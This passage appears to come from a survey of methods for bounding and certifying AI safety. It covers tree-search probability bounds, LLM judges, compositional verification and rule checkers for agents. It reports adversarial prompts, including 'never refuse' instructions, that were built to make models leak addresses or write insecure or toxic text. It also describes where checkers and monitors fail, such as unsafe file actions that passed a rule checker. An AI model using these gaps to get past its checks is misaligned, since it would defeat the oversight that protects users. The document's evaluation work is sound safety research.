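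| Replies | Probability | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| ls -la | 0.30 | Acceptable |
| ls | 0.18 | Acceptable |
| echo ~ | 0.10 | Acceptable |
| rm -rf /home | 0.09 | Unacceptable |
| Everything else | 0.33 | Not yet judged |

The probability of an acceptable reply is therefore between 0.58 and 0.91. "Acceptable" means only that the oracle did not reject the reply. The command "echo ~" prints the name of the user's home folder and doesn't list any files.

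If later tokens can't repair a violation, the tool can stop as soon as one occurs. In the example, every command that begins with "rm" or "chmod" is unacceptable however it continues. These commands have a total probability of 0.17, which lowers the upper limit to 0.83 and saves three runs.

BEAVER always extends the most probable unfinished reply and stops when every unresolved branch has a probability below a chosen tolerance. Wadhwa and colleagues proved that no method that extends one branch per run can reach the same tolerance in fewer runs. However, the tolerance applies to each branch separately. In the example, the tolerance is 0.08, but the unresolved branches have a total probability of 0.33.

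### What BEAVER found

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three kinds of failure: revealing email addresses from a leaked collection, writing insecure code and writing toxic text. For each kind, they used 300 prompts with instructions designed to provoke the failure, such as telling the model never to refuse. They called a prompt risky if the probability of an acceptable reply was below 90% and safe otherwise, but left it undecided if the bounds on that probability included 90%.

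| Model | Toxic text: risky | Safe | Undecided | Insecure code: risky | Safe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54 | 142 | 104 | 103 | 54 | 143 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 93 | 74 | 133 | 97 | 57 | 146 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 281 | 1 | 18 | 117 | 59 | 124 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 262 | 0 | 38 | 120 | 19 | 161 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 279 | 1 | 20 | 155 | 25 | 120 |

Qwen3-4B was much safer than Gemma on toxic text but about as safe on code. Each prompt took around two minutes to test, but testing many at once brought the time for 300 prompts below 25 minutes.

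On toxic text, BEAVER identified 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a method that draws random replies and adds up the exact probability of each new one, but that method must reach the same certainty as BEAVER. A tester who accepts 95% confidence can classify many of these prompts from a few replies. If three out of ten replies are acceptable, the Clopper–Pearson upper limit on the probability of an acceptable reply is 65%, well below the 90% threshold. Ten replies take at most 320 runs of the model, while BEAVER used an average of 595 for Gemma. BEAVER's advantage is that its bounds are certain, so errors do not accumulate over hundreds of prompts.

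The bounds can be combined with statistics to cover a distribution of prompts. For toxic text, 279 of 300 prompts were found to be risky for Llama, which gives a 95% interval of 89.5% to 95.6%. The lower end is a valid lower limit on the true share of risky prompts, but the upper end may be too low because undecided prompts are counted as not risky. This matters most for Qwen3-4B, whose interval is 13.8% to 22.8%. If all its undecided prompts were risky, the share in the sample would be 53%. The prompts were deliberately hostile instructions, so these figures don't describe ordinary use.

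### Limits of the tree search

The number of branches grows quickly with the length of the reply, so the experiments stopped at 16 tokens for email addresses and 32 for the other tasks. A reply that first becomes toxic at the fortieth token therefore counts as acceptable. Even at 32 tokens, much of the probability can remain unresolved. For Qwen3-4B on toxic text, the average gap between the two bounds was 0.22. Reducing the tolerance tenfold narrowed the gap only to 0.18 and took about seven times as many runs.

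Reasoning models write chains of thought that are too long to search completely, so Wadhwa and colleagues sampled 50 chains for each of ten prompts and applied BEAVER only to the answer that follows. When the code drafted in the chain passed the oracle, the final answer was still certified risky in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for another. In the cases they inspected, the draft had stopped before the insecure line. Reading the chain can therefore miss a risk, but the figures don't show that the models drafted secure code and then switched to insecure code.

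The result also depends on how the program chooses tokens, so a certificate for one setting does not cover another. The main experiments use the model's probabilities unchanged, which corresponds to a temperature of 1. (Temperature controls how strongly the program favours likely tokens.) If the program always takes the most likely token, no prompts remain undecided, and the number of risky coding prompts for Qwen3-4B falls from 103 to 85.

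Rounding causes a smaller problem. When Wadhwa and colleagues repeated the same test, between three and six of the 300 verdicts changed because the software running the model returned slightly different probabilities. The bounds are guaranteed only for the probabilities the tool received.

### Failures too rare to sample

Sampling can't show that a rare failure is possible until one of the samples fails. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) search the tree of possible replies for harmful ones and add up their probabilities. The sum is a guaranteed lower limit on the chance of a harmful reply.

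The search favours branches that are probable and whose internal vectors point in the direction given by the difference between the model's average vectors for 64 harmful and 64 harmless replies. If this direction is misleading, the search finds fewer harmful replies, but the lower limit is still correct because it includes only replies that the oracle judged harmful.

In one experiment, Llama 3.2 3B was asked for the best ways to rob a bank, and random sampling and the search were each allowed about 1,000 tokens. At a temperature of 0.4, random sampling produced no harmful reply, which gave an interval of 0 to 10% for the probability of one. The search found harmful replies with a total probability of about one in 750,000. The true probability is between this and 10%, a very wide range, but the search showed that it isn't zero. If it were at the lower limit, a tester would need over two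 million random replies for a 95% chance of seeing a harmful one.

The oracle can make such a finding look worse than it is. In a test about hacking a neighbour's Wi-Fi, the oracle counted a reply as harmful if it named any of three software packages. One of them, Scapy, is a general tool for working with network traffic. A reply that warned the user that hacking is illegal and then listed Scapy still counted as harmful.

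This method can show that a prompt is risky but never that it is safe. Wadhwa and colleagues also compared it with BEAVER, using their own implementation and the same budget for each prompt. On 50 toxicity prompts for Gemma, the method identified 20 as risky and BEAVER identified 47.

### Combining the tree with sampling

*Lumos* can call BEAVER as a tool, so that each sample yields a lower and an upper bound on a probability instead of a single verdict. The researchers used this to test whether adversarial instructions make a model reveal private email addresses. They wrote ten specifications and drew 50 prompts for each. For each prompt, they used an earlier version of BEAVER to bound the probability that the model's reply reveals no private address.

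Clopper–Pearson intervals need yes-or-no results, so the researchers used the empirical Bernstein method, which works for any numbers between 0 and 1. It subtracts a margin from the average of the 50 lower bounds and adds a margin to the average of the upper bounds. Each margin depends on how much the bounds it adjusts vary. For 95% confidence overall, each side may be wrong with a probability of at most 2.5%.

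For Qwen3-4B, the limits averaged 52% and 76% over the ten specifications, so the model reveals an address at least 24% of the time on average. For Llama-3.2-3B, they averaged 39% and 90%. But in a sample of one reply per prompt, 94% to 99% of replies revealed nothing for both models.

These results are compatible. The sampled replies used the models' default settings, which *Lumos* gives as the reason for the higher scores, while BEAVER considered every reply to which the model assigns some probability. The sampled figure is more relevant to a company that controls how its model chooses tokens, while the bounds are more relevant when the weights are public, because anyone can then change the settings.

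### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

All these guarantees concern the oracle's verdicts. For questions such as whether a reply is harmful, the oracle is often another language model, known as a judge. Suppose the judge flags a share t of the truly unacceptable replies and, by mistake, a share f of the acceptable ones. If the true failure rate is p, the judge flags

q = pt + (1 − p)f, and therefore p = (q − f) / (t − f).

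This extends the earlier correction for an oracle that makes both kinds of mistake equally often. The two kinds have very different effects when failures are rare. Suppose p is 1%, the judge catches 90% of failures, and it wrongly flags 2% of good replies. It flags 2.88% of all replies, and more than two-thirds of these flags are false alarms.

The formula recovers the true rate of 1%, but only if the tester knows t and f. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates both from a set of replies that people and the judge have labelled, and calculates an interval that accounts for the uncertainty from both this set and the test. For example, if people approve 500 replies and the judge flags ten of them, the 95% interval for f runs from about 1% to 3.6%. The failure rate in the example could then be anything from zero to 2.2%, even if t and q are known exactly. Collecting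 more verdicts from the judge would not narrow this range, because the uncertainty comes from the 500 human labels.

*Noisy but Valid* (2026) adjusts the pass mark for approving a model to account for the judge's mistakes, so that an unreliable model passes only with a small, chosen probability. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) combines a few expert-labelled replies with many more labelled only by the judge. All these methods assume that the judge makes mistakes at the same rate in the test as on the expert-labelled replies. This assumption can fail for a new model, whose bad replies may be harder to recognise.

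### A certified limit on the judge's error rate

Developers often train a judge on human-labelled examples. The judge's error rate on those examples tends to understate its error rate on new ones, because it learned from them. Testing the judge on held-out examples solves this, but labelled safety data can be scarce. In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) use the same examples to train the judge and to bound its error rate on new examples.

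Their method relies on the training having few possible outcomes. They begin with an existing judge, freeze its weights and train only a small adjustment that they can store in k bits. There are at most 2ᵏ such adjustments. A judge with a true error rate of r makes no mistake on n examples with probability (1 − r)ⁿ, so the probability that any of the judges with an error rate of at least r does so is at most

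2ᵏ(1 − r)ⁿ.

Setting this to 5% gives a limit of roughly r = (0.69k + 3)/n. With k = 0, this is the calculation that gave 299 samples. Each bit of training adds 0.69 to the numerator. The paper's bound comes from PAC-Bayes theory, which gives shorter descriptions more weight and also covers judges that make mistakes on the examples.

The size of the adjustment therefore matters a lot. For Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter judge with 32 layers, the smallest version trains one number per layer and stores it in two bits. These numbers take 64 bits, but a 16-bit scale for each layer would add 512. Lamb and colleagues use a single scale for all layers, which reduces the total from 576 bits to 80. With 792 examples and no mistakes, the simple calculation then gives a limit of 7% instead of 40%.

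The experiments covered five judges with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and four datasets of 792 to 300,567 examples. On the largest dataset, the certified limits on the error rate were between 17% and 23%, with 95% confidence. LoRA, a standard method of training the adjustments, needs 0.8 to 28 million bits and gave a limit of 100%, which is no guarantee. The compact judges had test error rates 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher than the judges trained with LoRA.

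The guarantee holds under several conditions:

- The labelled examples are independent and come from the same distribution as the replies that the judge will see in use.
- The model that writes the replies stays the same, including its weights, system prompt and way of choosing tokens.
- Nobody used the labelled examples to train the original judge.
- The human labels are correct.

The third condition could be violated because the datasets are public. If a developer had already trained its judge on one of them, the bound for that dataset would be invalid.

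An error rate of 17% is also too high to certify that failures are rare. The share of replies a judge flags can differ from the true failure rate by as much as the judge's error rate, so if the judge flags 1% of replies, the true rate could be as high as 18%. The overall error rate also doesn't distinguish false alarms from missed failures. If 1% of replies are harmful, a judge that approves everything misses every failure but has an error rate of only 1%.

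## Proving things about parts of a system instead of the whole model

Proofs that go layer by layer do not yet cover a whole language model, and a certified failure rate applies to only one distribution of prompts. Developers can still prove useful things about parts of a system. They can divide a network into stages, put a simple verified program around it, check each output separately, or use knowledge of how the model works to shorten the proof.

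### Dividing a network into stages

Assume-guarantee reasoning is a technique from program verification. Suppose a network consists of a stage N₁ followed by a stage N₂. A verifier proves two smaller statements:

- if the input lies in the set A, the output of N₁ lies in the set I
- if the input of N₂ lies in I, its output lies in the set G.

A network can be split into two stages and each verified separately. One proof shows that the first stage maps every input in a set A into an intermediate set I, which is usually a box. A second proof shows that the second stage maps every point in I into a set G. Together they prove that the whole network maps every input in A to an output in G. The verifier only needs enough memory for one stage at a time.

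The box's separate ranges can lose information. Take two stages with two values each:

Stage 1: u = x₁ + x₂ and v = x₁ − x₂

Stage 2: p = (u + v)/2 and q = (u − v)/2

The two stages together change nothing, since p = x₁ and q = x₂. If x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, the exact ranges of u and v are both −2 to 2. Analyzing the second stage from these ranges alone means allowing for u = 2 and v = 2 at once, which puts p between −2 and 2, twice its true range. Repeating this pair of stages ten times makes the computed range 1,024 times as wide as the true one, even though the analysis of each stage is exact for the ranges it is given. Adding the condition |u| + |v| ≤ 2 between the stages would give the exact range, but the tool would have to find that condition.

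*Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong, Shriver and colleagues, 2025) introduces CoVeNN, a tool that works with separate ranges but tries to tighten them. In the paper's example, a network takes one input between −2 and 2 and another between −1 and 1, and passes two values between its stages. The property to prove is that the first output exceeds the second.

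1. An ordinary verifier bounds these values by −5 to 5 and −10 to 10. The ranges are correct but too wide to prove the property in the second stage.
2. Searching for extreme values finds only −2 to 2 and −4 to 4, but the search may have missed some.
3. The tool tries ranges in between, −3 to 3 and −5 to 5. The verifier cannot prove these, but the bounds it computes in the attempt do prove −4 to 4 and −7 to 7.
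4. With these ranges, the second stage satisfies the property.

CoVeNN was tested on 140 robustness properties of seven networks with 10,000 to 706,000 parameters, using a graphics card with 24 GB of memory. With NeuralSAT as its underlying verifier, it proved 95 properties, or 45 without the tightening steps. NeuralSAT alone proved 14, and α,β-CROWN without expert tuning proved 11. For the deepest network, which has 110 layers, CoVeNN used three stages and proved 13 of 20 properties.

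CoVeNN uses the largest stages its verifier can handle, so there are few boundaries between them. The same approach would be harder for a language model, where Ladner and Althoff propose linking the proofs for all the blocks in this way. CoVeNN also cannot disprove a property, and its proofs depend on the underlying verifier being sound. That assumption deserves scrutiny for NeuralSAT, given the points it lost at VNN-COMP 2026.

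### From one decision to unlimited time

The other part of the system may be ordinary software or a physical device. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) proposed assume-guarantee reasoning for such systems. A more recent version starts from the safety property of the whole system and works out what the network must guarantee for that property to hold.

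Suppose a device has to keep a quantity x within 10 units of its target. Every minute, a neural controller changes x by some amount u, and outside influences then move it by at most 1 unit either way. The network's specification can be:

if −10 ≤ x ≤ 10, then −9 ≤ x + u ≤ 9.

This is a box and two linear inequalities, which suits the classic tools. After the outside influences act, x is again between −10 and 10, so the same proof covers every later minute. The ACAS Xu property about an intruder straight ahead doesn't link one decision to the next in this way.

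*Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) describes software that automates this division of work. The user writes the network's specification in the Vehicle language. The software sends it to the verifier Marabou and translates it for a theorem prover, where people write machine-checked proofs about the rest of the system. The same researchers used this method to prove that a medical device with a neural controller stays safe for an unlimited time.

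The proof depends on the mathematical model of the device, so in the example it no longer applies if outside influences can move x by 2 units. The embedding gap that Cordeiro and colleagues describe is a further problem for controllers that use a camera, because the proof about the rest of the system concerns real objects.

### A verified program around an unverified model

In the same example, a small program can make the device safe without any proof about the controller. The controller proposes a change u, and the program calculates x + u. If the result is between −9 and 9, the program carries out the change. Otherwise it uses the fixed fallback u = −x/2, which puts x between −5 and 5. The safety proof holds for any controller, including a language model.

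The program still needs a correct reading of x, and the fallback has to be available whenever the program triggers it. A heater can switch off at any time, but an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so its safety program has to intervene while there is still room to turn. The proof also doesn't guarantee that the controller is useful, since a bad one could trigger the fallback every minute and the system would still be safe.

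An input filter applies the same idea before the model runs. A program can easily enforce a maximum length or a list of permitted commands. Filtering by meaning usually requires a learned classifier, such as the one in the safeNLP benchmark that recognises medical questions. A chatbot could give these questions a fixed reply, but the proofs about the classifier do not cover every medical question.

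Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, tested a program that checks an AI agent's actions against a set of rules before they take effect. The agent used GPT-5 and could list, move and delete files in a test folder. The conditions in the rules included whether a file was inside the folder, its age, its owner and how many files the agent had already deleted. Koomullil proved in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, that every step of an approved sequence satisfies the rules.

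In a preliminary trial, GPT-5 refused over 95% of the malicious instructions, so Koomullil inserted 18 unsafe actions directly. The program blocked 12 of them, or 67%, well short of the 95% target. A simple list of forbidden text patterns blocked five. Of the six actions that the program allowed, five were deletions within a limit of five, so they were arguably not failures, and the program blocked the next deletion in that series. The other allowed action moved a recently changed file, and nobody had written an age rule for moving files. The Lean proof was correct in every case, because it covers only the rules that people wrote.

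### Checking each output

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. If a language model writes a proof in Lean, a small program can check every step, however the model found the proof. Similarly, a program can check that every parcel in a delivery plan arrives on time and no van is overloaded, even if finding the plan took a long search. The checker has to be correct, but the model can be unreliable, because the checker will reject its wrong answers.

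The specification still has to express what the user wants. Suppose a model writes a program to sort a list and proves that the program's output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list also satisfies this condition, so the user must also require that the output contain the same items as the input.

In larger programs, fitting parts together is again a problem, because what one function guarantees has to match what the next one assumes. *Local Success Does Not Compose* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on programs of two to five interacting functions in Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker. The models struggled to write specifications that worked together. If the checker is sound, such failures leave the user without a verified program but do not produce a false guarantee.

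The proofs that Marabou produces are another example. Isac and colleagues found that checking them was usually considerably faster than the original verification. Many tools gain speed by verifying a simplified network, but earlier proof-producing verifiers did not support this. In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks (Extended Abstract)*, Elboher, Isac and colleagues divide the proof into two parts, one showing that the simplified network satisfies the property and the other showing that the result carries over to the original network.

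### Where the trust boundary lies

Most answers from a language model are in ordinary prose, which no proof checker can accept or reject as a whole. Koomullil therefore draws a trust boundary between the steps that rely on a model's judgement and the calculations that Lean can check. One of the certificates concerns a system that answers questions from retrieved documents:

| Step | What Lean checks | What remains an assumption |
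|---|---|---|
| Retrieve documents | Nothing about their truth | The documents are accurate |
| Split the answer into claims | The claims, put back together, match the answer | The claims keep its meaning |
| Score how far each document supports or contradicts each claim | The scores have the right form | The scores are right |
| Classify the claims and add up their weights | The whole calculation | None |
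| Release or block the answer | The rule was followed | The chosen thresholds are suitable |

The system releases an answer only if enough of its content is supported and little enough is contradicted. Koomullil illustrates this with an invented medical answer. A claim counts as supported if its highest support score is at least 0.70, and as contradicted if its highest contradiction score is at least 0.50.

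| Claim | Weight | Support | Contradiction | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 3 | 0.92 | 0.03 | Supported |
| Recommended drug | 2 | 0.88 | 0.04 | Supported |
| Dose frequency | 1 | 0.81 | 0.02 | Supported |
| The allergy check is clear | 1.5 | 0.45 | 0.71 | Contradicted |
| Follow-up schedule | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.20 | Unknown |

The supported claims make up 75% of the total weight, so a system that only measures support might release the answer, while one that allows no contradictions would block it.

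Koomullil also proposes releasing the largest part of the answer that satisfies all the rules. In the example, one rule forbids recommending the drug unless the allergy claim has support. The system therefore drops the drug, the allergy claim and the follow-up schedule, and releases the diagnosis and the dose frequency. No rule connects the dose frequency to the drug, so this output satisfies every rule, but the patient's doctor would read how often to give a drug that the answer no longer names.

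In an experiment with contradictions inserted into question-answering data, the certificate caught every contradiction and wrongly blocked 6.4% of unaltered answers. A method based on text similarity had to block at least 26.6% of unaltered answers to catch every contradiction. Koomullil had revised the hypotheses in earlier rounds of this experiment, so an independent repetition would be useful.

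Across all the certificates, five assumptions remain that no proof can remove:

- the system has correctly labelled which rewordings keep the meaning of a text
- the support and contradiction scores are right
- the separate claims faithfully represent the answer
- the confidence scores for steps of reasoning are not too high
- repeated samples from a model are independent.

The certificate doesn't cover whether the documents are true. As Koomullil notes, a system that retrieves propaganda "still produces well-grounded propaganda". Checking a finished certificate takes about a second or less. Producing one could take 5 to 20 times as much computation as an ordinary answer, though this is a rough estimate.

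### Short proofs from an understanding of the model

Running a model on every possible input proves its exact accuracy but is rarely practical. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) shortens the proof by using findings from mechanistic interpretability, the study of the algorithms that a trained network has learned.

Their model was a transformer with one attention layer and about 8,300 weights, trained to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. They trained 151 such models from different random starting points, with an average accuracy of 99.92%.

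All the models had learned the same method, which is to give larger numbers more attention and copy the number that gets the most. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies its attention by about 3.4. If the other three numbers are each 1 smaller than the largest, the largest gets about 53% of the attention. If they are each 5 smaller, it gets over 99%.

Gross and colleagues used this structure to reduce the number of cases. They proved that if such a model is right on certain simple inputs with at most three different numbers, it is also right on the more varied inputs made from the same numbers. The number of cases is then on the order of 64³ instead of 64⁴. Checking only pairs of numbers and assuming the worst about the rest gives even shorter proofs.

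| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷, about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵, about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Pairs of numbers, with the worst case for the rest | 2²¹, about 2 million | 70.2% |

The shortest of these proofs lose accuracy for the same reason as the two stages with separate ranges. To find the smallest value of f(x, y) + g(y, z), a short proof minimises f and g separately, possibly at different values of y. Moving the part of g that depends mainly on y into f reduces this error. Without this step, the last bound in the table falls from 70.2% to 34.9%.

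A wrong explanation of the model can weaken the bound or lengthen the proof, but it cannot make such a proof false, because the proof assumes the worst about everything the explanation leaves out. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to judge explanations. Better explanations give tighter bounds from shorter proofs. The guarantee is an average, so it does not identify which inputs are safe.

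Small unexplained differences are the main obstacle to proving things about larger models. When Gross and colleagues approximated several of the model's matrices and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, their bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. Some of their proofs guaranteed an accuracy of only about 0.0003%.

They also had to write the proofs by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how to automate this for a language model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories. A crosscoder is a simpler network that describes the values in many layers with one shared list of features. The error after each layer is at most

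K × (error after the previous layer) + new error,

where K is the most that the layer can magnify a difference. The new error is large when several features affect the same neuron. Training the crosscoder to avoid this raised the strongest feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30% to 80%, while the crosscoder's own reconstruction error rose by 20%. The bounds are informative within single feed-forward layers, but there is still no useful bound for the whole model.

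### Circuits that match the model

A circuit is a part of a network that researchers believe is responsible for a certain behaviour. They usually test it on sample inputs while holding the rest of the network constant. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) instead prove that the circuit's output stays within a distance δ of the full network's output for every input in a continuous region. They place a copy of the circuit beside the network, give both the same input, and use α,β-CROWN to bound the difference between their outputs.

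On standard image networks, circuits found by sampling stopped matching the network after tiny changes to the input, while the proved circuits matched it throughout the region. If the circuit satisfies a property by a margin larger than δ, the full network satisfies it too. However, the method is still limited by network size, because the verifier has to process the full network as well as the circuit.

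A proved circuit may also contain parts that it doesn't need. Suppose a network takes the bits x₁ and x₂ and outputs x₂, and a circuit combines x₂ and two copies of x₁ with "exclusive or", which outputs 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. The two copies of x₁ cancel, so removing both leaves a smaller circuit that is still correct. But removing any single part gives a wrong result, so an algorithm that tries to remove one part at a time would keep all three.

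### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes extending such guarantees to the effects that an AI system has on the world. The approach combines a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The device that keeps x near its target is a very small case, in which the world model is the limit of 1 unit on outside influences and the specification is that x stay within 10 units of the target.

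Andrew Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that formal verification cannot work for the harms people worry about most. A proof is about symbols, and it applies to the world only as far as the model of the world it relies on is accurate. Whether a new molecule will injure people depends on the chemistry of the human body, and whether a message will cause a panic depends on who reads it and what they already believe. Nobody has models of bodies or societies precise enough for a proof, or the measurements needed to fill in their starting conditions.

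Defenders can reply that a world model needs only enough detail for the specification, and that it can cover uncertainty with a wide range of possibilities. The limit of 1 unit in the example covers every outside influence up to that size, whatever its cause. Engineers design bridges in the same way, without predicting each gust of wind.

But widening the range leaves fewer safe controllers. If outside influences could move x by 10 units, the only safe controller would be one that returns x exactly to its target every minute, and if they could move it by 11, no controller would be safe. For a system that advises millions of people, a range that includes everything they might do with the advice would probably rule out giving any advice at all.

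Another reply is to limit what the AI system can affect. If a system only proposes settings for a power grid and a verified program checks them, verifying it requires a model of the grid but not of society. This is a good answer for such systems, and the 2026 proof for a medical device supports it. It doesn't help with a general assistant, whose purpose is to talk to people.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025), whose lead author also co-wrote the 2024 proposal, suggests that an AI system without goals of its own could estimate the chance that another system's action will cause harm, and block the action if the chance is too high. This doesn't require exact predictions, but the protection depends on how accurate the estimates are.

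Koomullil accepts much of Dickson's point. The 2026 certificates are intended only for "computational verification", which means proving that an output satisfies a stated rule given the pipeline's inputs. Koomullil does not attempt to prove that a diagnosis is correct, which would require a formal description of the world.

The disagreement is partly about whether AI systems will be able to write good world models. Even if they can, a proof checker can only catch errors in the proof. Checking whether the world model is accurate requires observations, which are scarce for disasters that have never happened.
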